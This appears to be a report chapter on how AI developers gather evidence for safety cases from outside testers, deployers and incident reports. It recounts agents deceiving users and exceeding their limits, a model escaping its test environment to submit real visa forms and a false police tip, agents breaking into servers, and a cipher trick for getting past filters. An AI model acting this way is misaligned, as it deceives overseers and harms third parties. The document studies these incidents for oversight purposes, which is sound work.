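In early 2026 METR tried an arrangement that gave companies less control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company's use of AI over a period, rather than a single model at release, so that it could repeat the assessment regularly.

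The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also ran its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

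METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. It also found that, on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish or appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

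METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could reveal, but the agreements gave them no right to approve the public report. They had "no editorial control", according to METR's announcement, reposted by backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. As a courtesy, METR showed them a draft one week before the planned publication date and made minor changes in response to their comments.

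METR disclosed that the companies kept other forms of influence. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore leave easily, and readers cannot know whether other companies began the process and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither well supported nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It said it made several of these choices partly because it needed good working relationships.

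Part of the evidence was METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of real incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It contains 44 incidents, and METR adds more as it finds them.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies in the pilot, reporting anonymously | 2 |

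METR scored each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five of these, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs in any of these incidents, so METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. A Claude model made the finer distinctions in severity, often from short public descriptions.

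The incident counts from each source reflect disclosure more than how often agents misbehave. Nearly half of the incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, probably in part because Anthropic publishes more detail. Ranking the companies by number of incidents would penalise the one that reported most. METR's 18 incidents were a selection from more than 100 task solutions that it judged to be cheating. The four companies together contributed only two incidents that were not already public. Because those two are anonymous, readers cannot tell which company's safety case they weaken.

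METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught. One such incident, the January break-in, had already happened, but Anthropic did not find it in its own transcripts until August. Before then, Anthropic could not have shared it with METR under any agreement.

The terms changed again in the autumn, when six METR employees began working inside Anthropic. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can demand some redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief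 executive had promised.

An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

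| Arrangement | Did the company have to approve the report? | What could it remove? | Do readers learn about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Yes | Material that OpenAI considered confidential | Yes, METR mentioned the one material edit |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | No | Non-public facts about itself | Only if METR judged them highly relevant |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, late 2026 | No | Any non-public information | Yes, with descriptions of the removals important to the conclusions |

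Redaction makes no difference to the developer's own safety case, because the developer has the evidence, but it matters to everyone else who wants to assess that case. A published conclusion is useful to them, but they have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

### Government testers

Governments can test for dangers that companies cannot easily test for themselves. The Forum mentions classified subjects, where developers may lack both the data and the expertise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its testers include the US and UK institutes and that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Some government findings therefore reach OpenAI, which publishes some of them. But in its post about external testing, OpenAI quotes its contracts with private testers at length and mentions the two institutes only in passing. It does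 not explain there whether the institutes send it transcripts and methods or only their conclusions.

The difference matters when a test relies on secrets. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute tells a developer that its model would substantially help someone make a nerve agent, but cannot explain why because the test uses classified chemistry. The developer can hold back the model, but it cannot look for a scoring error or trace the cause, and it would have to ask the institute to test again to find out whether a repair had worked. It may also be unable to describe the finding in a published safety case.

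A clean result is harder to use. If the attack methods are secret, the developer doesn't know which ones the institute tried, and may assume that the institute tested for a danger it never considered. The institute could reduce this problem without revealing any chemistry by stating which version of the model it tested, whether safeguards were on, how much effort it spent, and how often its test detects a model known to be unsafe.

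Government testers can also cause incidents. During one of the UK institute's tests, agents running on Mythos 5 targeted real people. An agreement with a government tester should therefore cover accidents during the test as well as its results.

In the United States, even the rules for government testing are secret. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and then sued for it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government handed over 132 pages in September, with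 nearly everything of substance redacted. The pages showed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

The public therefore does not know which dangers the government tests for, what counts as a pass, or whether a developer receives a list of faults or only permission to proceed. A developer might state in its safety case that its model passed, but readers could not judge how much the pass should reassure them. A developer that knows more than the public may be able to rely on the result internally.

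### Researchers without a contract

Many people test released models without any agreement with the developer. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call only these testers "third-party" and call hired testers "second-party". The Forum, however, calls hired testers third parties. Independent researchers choose their own questions, so they can find problems that no contract covers, and they need nobody's approval to publish.

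The law can discourage outside testers from looking for flaws. Developers' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, would cover much ordinary safety research. A researcher who sends a model thousands of dangerous requests to see how often it complies could lose her account or face a lawsuit. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers who do find flaws never report them, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. Some companies pay for reports of security flaws but not of other failures, such as dangerous advice.

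Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbour, in which the developer would publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against researchers unless it had evidence that they had broken the rules. They also want developers to accept anonymous reports, and reports of a wider range of flaws.

Criminals might pretend to be researchers. The condition about rules limits this risk, because a developer could still act against someone who stole data or attacked its customers. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so it doesn't protect researchers from prosecutors or from other businesses whose systems a test has affected. If the promise covers only lawsuits, the developer could still close a researcher's account and end the research.

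A safe harbour produces more reports and also makes silence more informative. In the earlier example, silence from a tester who would always report bad news lowered the chance that the model was unsafe from 4.5% to 1.9%. If independent researchers had tested the model equally well but, fearing the consequences, would report bad news only 16% of the time, their silence would lower it only to 4.1%. A developer that threatens researchers, or leaves them unsure of their position, cannot fairly use their lack of complaints in its safety case.

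### Whether testers should reveal their methods

A tester who gives a developer all its test questions may ruin the test, because the developer could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. A later pass would then mean very little. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests that companies report. Methods can also spread beyond the developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had read the paper on ExploitGym.

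Developers have a strong argument for seeing the methods because tests often contain mistakes. According to the Forum, people who rerun tests find coding errors, biased scoring and results that change with small differences in wording. In the gpt-oss review, METR recommended further checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version turned out to have overstated models' ability. OpenAI fixed the problem and retested every model. An outside tester's private test could contain the same kind of error, which might lead a developer to delay a release or weaken a useful product unnecessarily.

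How much a developer needs to know about an outside tester's method depends on the result. If a model breaks out of a sealed environment, the transcript shows that it can do so, even if the tester keeps its other tasks secret. The developer still needs enough detail to judge how realistic the set-up was, but it can start looking for the cause straight away. A clean result has no such transcript, and its value depends entirely on how hard and how well the tester tried. A developer should therefore give little weight to a clean result from a test it cannot inspect.

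A tester can also reveal only part of a test. Suppose it splits 200 tasks at random into two halves and gives the developer one half. The model fails 30 tasks in each half. After the developer retrains it, the model fails only 5 of the tasks the developer saw but 28 of the others. The developer has taught the model the tasks it saw without repairing the weakness. If failures had fallen to about 5 in both halves, the retraining would probably have repaired it.

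Another option is to let a trusted outsider inspect the full method and vouch for it. This protects the tasks, but everyone else must still rely on one more private judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that nobody can develop safety standards that way, because researchers have not yet settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Splitting the tasks avoids some of this difficulty, but it works only when a tester has many similar tasks and can disclose some of them. A government test with only a few classified tasks may not allow this, since disclosing even one could reveal the classified information.

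## Obtaining evidence from deployers and users

Unlike outside testers, who look for faults deliberately, deployers and users come across them while doing something else and seldom report them to the developer. A developer can observe some of this use directly, but how much depends on where the model runs and on the contract. Several of those contracts changed during 2026.

### What the developer sees in each type of deployment

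A developer runs the model, the tools and the accounts in its own app, so it can read whole conversations and connect them to a user. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the terms for the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems scan them for harmful content.

Businesses mostly connect their own software to a model through a programming interface (API). By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. The developer sees much the same text as it does in its own app, but the customer owns the software around the model.

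Zero-retention agreements, which OpenAI also offers some testers, leave the developer with no transcripts to search. Automated filters still check each request, and Anthropic keeps the results, so it can count how often a filter fired. But if Anthropic later builds a better filter, it cannot run that filter on earlier traffic. Anthropic is temporarily letting eligible customers use its Fable models under these agreements for internal applications.

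When a developer's model runs on another company's cloud, the product determines what data is kept and who can see it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many developers' models through its Bedrock service. In June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. AWS also sells a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, which follows the same retention policy as Anthropic's own API, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. On Microsoft's Foundry service, Microsoft states that Anthropic runs the model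 and processes the data, and InfoQ (2026) reports that flagged content can go to Anthropic's safety staff. If a safety case says only that customers use the model on a cloud platform, the reader therefore learns almost nothing about what the developer could have seen.

Anthropic sees even less of how its models are used in classified government networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War (as the US Department of Defense now calls itself), describes the limits. The department uses special models called Claude Gov. Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model already in place. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's ban on using Claude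 for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans exists only as a contract term, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

People who download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it on their own machines without sending the developer anything. A cloud company that hosts such a model may not collect anything either. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it will keep flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but it exempts the downloadable gpt-oss models.

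The table gives one claim of each kind for each deployment.

| Where the model runs | A claim the developer can check itself | A claim for which it needs someone else's records |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The model refuses nearly all requests for help with a nerve agent | Nobody has used its answers to make one |
| API with 30-day logs | Agents rarely try to get round an instruction | When they did, they damaged nothing |
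| Zero retention | The filters flag fewer than one request in 10,000 | The filters miss very little |
| Amazon Bedrock | The safeguards held in the developer's own tests | Customers rarely get past them |
| Classified network | The model passed the developer's tests before delivery | A person reviews every decision to use force |
| Downloaded weights | The released version cannot help a novice attack a power grid | Nor can the versions that strangers have retrained |

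### A harm that no transcript contains

Even a developer that keeps every exchange sees only text. When a customer's agent uses a tool, the developer can read the tool's name, the customer's description of it and any result the customer's software returns. It cannot see what the tool is permitted to change, whom the change affects or what happened as a result.

Suppose an electricity supplier uses an agent to close dormant accounts. The model's developer claims in its safety case that agents built on the model ask a person for approval before doing anything that could seriously injure someone. The developer checks this by scanning logged exchanges for dangerous actions that nobody approved.

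For each of 1,200 accounts, the agent receives a short summary, for instance that nobody has paid since March or answered two letters. It then calls a tool named "close account", and the supplier's software returns a message that the account is closed. A careful person could read every exchange and find only routine office work.

| Record | Who holds it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with the model | The developer, for 30 days | 1,200 ordinary closures and no errors |
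| Settings of the tool | The supplier | Since an update in spring, closing an account also switches off the electricity meter |
| Register of vulnerable customers | The supplier | 14 of the 1,200 homes depend on powered medical equipment |
| Complaints | The supplier | One resident went to hospital when the power failed |

The claim is false in this deployment, because the agent endangered 14 households without asking anyone. The model may not be to blame, since nobody had told it what the tool did. But the developer's method of checking is at fault, because it relies on a tool's name to identify the tool's effects, both here and for every other customer.

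The 30-day limit also means that if the resident's complaint takes six weeks to reach the people who run the agent, the developer has probably deleted its part of the record by then. Anthropic found its January break-in seven months later, in August, only because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) gives an estimate of 120 children killed. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

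American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a military software platform built by Palantir. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Two days before the strike, Anthropic's chief executive had described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Department of War for work such as intelligence analysis (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Stan reports that Maven ran Claude. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but on 5 March the department was still giving its staff 180 days to remove them, so Claude was very probably still in place on the day of the strike.

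Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Iran school strike. That fits what Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April, that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon started an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

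AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). In the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, a human made the final decision. Even if Maven did recommend the school, Claude may not have contributed, because Claude was only one component of a large system.

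The strike's relevance to a safety case depends on what Claude did. If Claude played no part, the strike is not evidence about the model. If it accurately summarised old intelligence that still showed a military site, the fault lay in the data and in how people used the summary. If it dropped a warning or sounded more certain than its sources, that would count against any claim that it is reliable enough for such work. The department's prompts and Claude's answers for that target would probably show which of these happened, but Anthropic does not have them.

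Amodei also said that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Anthropic has no way to check this claim about the deployment, and it would also need to know how closely the human reviewed each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets in advance. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

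Customers tell Anthropic about some problems. When the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic heard about it and worked with the agency to fix it. Anthropic told the court that government customers had otherwise given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. But customers have much more reason to report a refusal that gets in their way than harm to a stranger, so Anthropic should give little weight to a lack of complaints from military users.

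Asking questions can also be risky for developers. In the memorandum justifying its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the department complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. The complaint concerned a comment that an unnamed executive had made to a software vendor, and the record does not show what the executive's concern was. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to ask a military customer what happened.

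### Reporting clauses, shared monitoring and frozen logs

The cheapest remedy is a contract clause requiring customers to report certain events. To be useful, the clause has to define those events by what the customer can see. The electricity supplier would recognise that an agent had done something that injured someone, cost more than a set amount or needed a person to reverse it, but it would never recognise its closed accounts as "misaligned behaviour". The clause should also set a deadline, name the person who receives the report and let the customer leave out names and trade secrets.

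Customers have reasons to resist reporting, since a report may amount to an admission in a later lawsuit, and a bank or law firm may owe its own clients secrecy. When a developer sells through a cloud company, it has no contract with the final customer and needs the cloud company to pass the clause on. AWS already passes on a similar condition, reviewing customers' exchanges with a model only if the model's developer requires it. But AWS does not say in its published terms whether it tells those developers what its reviewers conclude. A developer could ask for the number of confirmed violations of each type without seeing any prompts.

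A second remedy is to let software search the exchanges without letting the developer's staff read them. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced systems like this in the late summer of 2026, because their existing filters for zero-retention customers judged each exchange separately and could miss a task that a skilled attacker had spread over many sessions and accounts. OpenAI notes that an agent may also go wrong gradually, for example by carrying on after someone has told it to stop.

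Customer pressure led Anthropic to reverse a data retention requirement. When it imposed 30-day retention with Fable 5 in June, Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' access to the model (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*). Privacy rules prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the model, and Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A developer that demands more evidence than its rivals do may lose the customers whose evidence it most needs.

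In both systems, the customer can keep the exchanges in storage it controls, and automated monitoring looks for patterns across them. The two differ in what the developer learns. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it will see the category and severity of each alert, but none of the content unless the customer shares it. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff review them, and the company does not say how much it will learn about them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers who store the data have to pay their cloud provider for storage and find people to review the alerts.

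These systems protect privacy well, and they preserve exchanges that perhaps nobody would have kept under the old zero-retention terms. But they have two weaknesses for a safety case. The customer reviews its own alerts, and it may not want to tell the developer that an employee tried to build a cyberweapon. The monitoring also covers only particular dangers. Anthropic lists attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, so the electricity supplier's closed accounts would not raise an alert.

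The developer could learn much more from the alerts by also asking how many the customer's staff confirmed and how many they dismissed as false alarms. Suppose a customer receives 100 alerts in a quarter, and its staff confirm three and dismiss 97. The customer can report those two numbers without revealing confidential content. From the total alone, the developer can't tell whether the customer is dangerous or the filter is badly tuned. With the breakdown, it can estimate how much real misuse its alerts represent and whether the software is getting better.

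After an incident, the developer and the deployer both need to stop deleting records. Anthropic keeps exchanges beyond the usual 30 days if they are part of a safety investigation, and OpenAI can do so where reasonably necessary to protect others from harm, but someone has to alert the company before the 30 days run out. A contract could require each side to preserve its records within a day of a credible report and exchange the parts that cover the same period. OpenAI and Hugging Face realized they were investigating the same intrusion only when they compared credentials, and a rule like this would have made them do so sooner. It would require storage and lawyers' time, and it would risk exposing secrets unrelated to the incident. The two sides could limit that risk by giving both sets of logs to an outside investigator.

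OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but it must notify the customer in writing beforehand. Advance notice is fair to an honest customer whose account someone has stolen, but it also alerts a dishonest one, who can then go elsewhere.

None of these remedies reaches people who run downloaded weights, because those people need no continuing contract with the developer. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover every company between a model and its users. For an open model, that would include firms that host it, retrain it or build agents on it.

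### Duties on deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these duties into law. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the organisation identifies a serious incident, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure, it must immediately inform the system's provider and then the authorities. Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the complaint about the electricity meter, unlike the developer's 30 days.

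The duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure, as well as AI in certain regulated products. An agent that writes a company's software would usually not count as high-risk. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to a case like Minab even if a European army had carried out the strike.

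The "provider" that must receive the report is often not the model's developer. If a bank buys a recruitment tool from a software firm that built it on Claude, the firm is normally the provider. The bank must report incidents to the firm, but Article 26 does not require the firm to tell Anthropic. A developer that wants to hear about such incidents still needs a clause in its contract with the firm that requires the firm to report them. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report incidents, but they can report only the ones they learn about.

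The Act as first passed applied the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A developer writing a safety case in late 2026 therefore can't assume that its European customers already have to keep these logs or send these reports.

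### The comparison with drug safety

Drug makers have a more demanding duty. US regulations require a company to promptly review all the information about side effects it receives from any source, including patients, doctors and the scientific literature. The company must tell the regulator within 15 days about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. EU law has a similar rule. A company that ignores patients' reports of side effects breaks the law even if its own trials were sound.

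AI developers could copy this system straight away in one respect, by accepting reports that don't prove the cause. A side-effect report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, and specialists look for patterns later. A comparable AI report might give the model's version, the date, the tools the agent had and what happened. The electricity supplier could have filled that in without any theory of the cause. But doctors fail to report most side effects, so a developer with a similar system would still have to estimate what share of incidents gets reported.

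The comparison with drugs holds only partly, because reports about AI agents are harder to pool. Every patient on a given dose takes the same drug, so investigators can combine reports from thousands of hospitals. An agent that closes accounts for a supplier and one that reviews code for a bank may run on the same model but could do harm in quite different ways. Matias and Zhang add that AI incidents have no common reporting standard, so even similar cases may be hard to match.

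Doctors can also remove a patient's name and still send a useful report. An AI deployer's confidential material is often the evidence itself, such as a bank's source code or an army's list of targets, so removing it may leave nothing to investigate.

Models also change much faster than drugs. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the end of August and Fable 5.2 in November. A report that takes three months to arrive may describe a model that most customers no longer use. Unless the developer finds out whether the newer version has the same fault, it will learn little from the report about the model its safety case now covers.

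An AI developer can rerun a customer's task a hundred times on both the old model and the new one, provided that the customer has kept the exchange, will hand it over and can describe what its tools did. This is an advantage over drug makers, which can seldom give a patient the suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns.

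## Reporting flaws and incidents, and sharing them between developers

A contract can require a customer to tell the developer what went wrong. Other people who see a model misbehave, such as a student who finds a flaw by chance or a company whose server an agent has damaged, have no such contract. Their reports have to be passed on several times before they can affect a safety case, and can get lost each time.

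### From the finder to the safety case

In July 2023, researchers including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever eventually made it print passages it had memorised in training, some containing people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before publishing in November.

The researchers were looking for the flaw, knew whose model they were attacking, and knew whom to tell. Most people who find flaws lack at least one of these advantages. People may not notice a model's mistake if it looks like something a careless person would do. If they do notice, they may not be able to trace it, because many products don't reveal whose model they run on, and nothing identifies the model behind an agent that turns up on a stranger's server. Even with a detailed log, Hugging Face guessed wrongly about where its intruder came from.

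Someone who finds a flaw and knows which model is involved still has to decide whom to tell. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer another customer's balance. The bank can switch the chatbot off, the software firm that built it can reduce its permissions, and the model's developer can check whether the model ignores privacy instructions elsewhere. The customer will probably complain to the bank, which will fix its own problem and may see no reason to tell the other two.

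The people who sort through a developer's many complaints need a list of the safety case's claims, and should forward any report that contradicts one of them, however trivial the harm. Product teams usually sort reports by how much harm a flaw does, which is the wrong test for a safety case. Suppose a student reports that a model will write a rude limerick if she puts the request in a simple cipher. A product team might reasonably close the report because the limerick is harmless. But if the safety case claims that a filter checks every request for signs of weapons work, the limerick suggests that the filter can't read the cipher.

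Staff then have to confirm the flaw, which is difficult because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt works in 3% of attempts, someone who tries it ten times has a 74% chance of never seeing it work, and may tell the finder the flaw doesn't exist. It takes about 100 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The finder can help by stating how many attempts she made and which model version and settings she used.

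If the flaw is real, the developer has to work out who else it affects and tell them. It should also tell the finder what it did, so she can object if staff misunderstood her report. If she retries the prompt after the repair, the developer gets an extra test from somebody who knows the flaw well.

### A common form, bounties and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for the AI industry to handle flaws much as the software industry handles security bugs. Its three proposals would each fix a different part of this path.

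One proposal is a standard flaw report, in which the finder would record the system and version, the date, what she did, what happened, how to reproduce it, which of the developer's policies it seems to break, and how badly and how often it could affect people. She would fill in more fields if somebody had already come to harm or an attacker could exploit the flaw. The developer's staff could sort and confirm reports much more quickly with this form. But they could not tell from it which claim in the safety case a report contradicts, because the finder usually hasn't seen the safety case.

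A flaw bounty rewards people for reporting a much wider range of flaws than the usual payments for security bugs cover. Developers have tried narrow versions. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get past its ChatGPT agent's safeguards on ten biology questions. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a similar bypass of its own biological filters. OpenAI's rules put participants' prompts and findings under a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI would have learned of a successful attack but a rival with the same weakness would not have.

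An unclaimed bounty is better evidence than an ordinary lack of reports, because the developer knows that people tried and had a reason to report success. But it supports only the claim that nobody willing to sell such a prompt for $25,000 had found one by the closing date. A criminal group could well value it at more than that.

The third proposal is a coordination centre that would receive each report once and send it to everyone affected. Longpre et al. note that many flaws transfer between developers' models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Someone who reports such a flaw to only one company therefore leaves the others exposed. The software industry has had a centre like this at Carnegie Mellon University since 1988. The centre normally publishes a flaw 45 days after learning of it, whether or not the manufacturer has fixed it.

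The centre's job would be harder for AI. When a widely used piece of software has a bug, the centre can look up which products contain that software. To find out which models share a jailbreak, it would have to try the jailbreak on each of them, which requires access, staff and permission. Repairs may also require retraining a model, which can take longer than 45 days, and each additional company that receives a working attack could leak it.

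By late 2026, parts of the system existed. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from the press and the public, but its founder, Sean McGregor, wrote in June that the effort was probably at an impasse unless companies brought their legal and engineering departments closer together. Engineers have most of the data, but lawyers have reasons to keep it inside the company. The Coalition for Secure AI has published a framework for responding to AI incidents. *Preparing for AI incidents* (Hengesbaugh, 2026) recommends it to organisations updating their plans for cyberattacks. The framework can help a company respond to its own incidents, but someone still has to share the findings with the other companies affected.

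The US standards agency NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the sharing of incident information, and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, as matters for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

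On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that no reporting form would have revealed, because the people affected did not know a model was involved.

In one of them, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that nobody had compromised its systems.

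In July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model's claim to recall someone "matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these and other cases into four groups: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal effect on the world and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It has since restricted some kinds of internet access during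 testing.

That ranking is reasonable if it measures harm, though a false tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. For a safety case, which claims the incidents contradict matters more than the harm. If a model replaces a broken practice form with the real one, that contradicts the claim that tests stay inside the test environment. This requires no hacking, so a search of transcripts for break-ins could easily miss it.

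The State Department received 20 incomplete applications and the police received an anonymous tip. Neither was unusual enough to prompt a call to an AI company, and only Anthropic had records that could explain them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published its account the next day. The police complained that detecting and reporting the tip took roughly two months.

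Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every agency involved but did not publicly name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, other developers cannot check whether their own models visited the same websites.

### What the rules require

The White House responded the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up that month, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that doing so "is not optional". The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cited no statute, and Curi and colleagues note that it did not make clear what would happen to companies that did not comply. A few days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. NIST, NSA and CISA then published voluntary guidance,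 *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

State and European laws are more specific. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state rewrote to follow California's definitions closely, takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both with an Illinois law. The EU's AI Act imposes a general duty on developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds the details.

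| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | US federal steps, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | All AI companies, according to the White House; the guidance is voluntary |
| To whom | State Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Federal officials, affected parties and the public |
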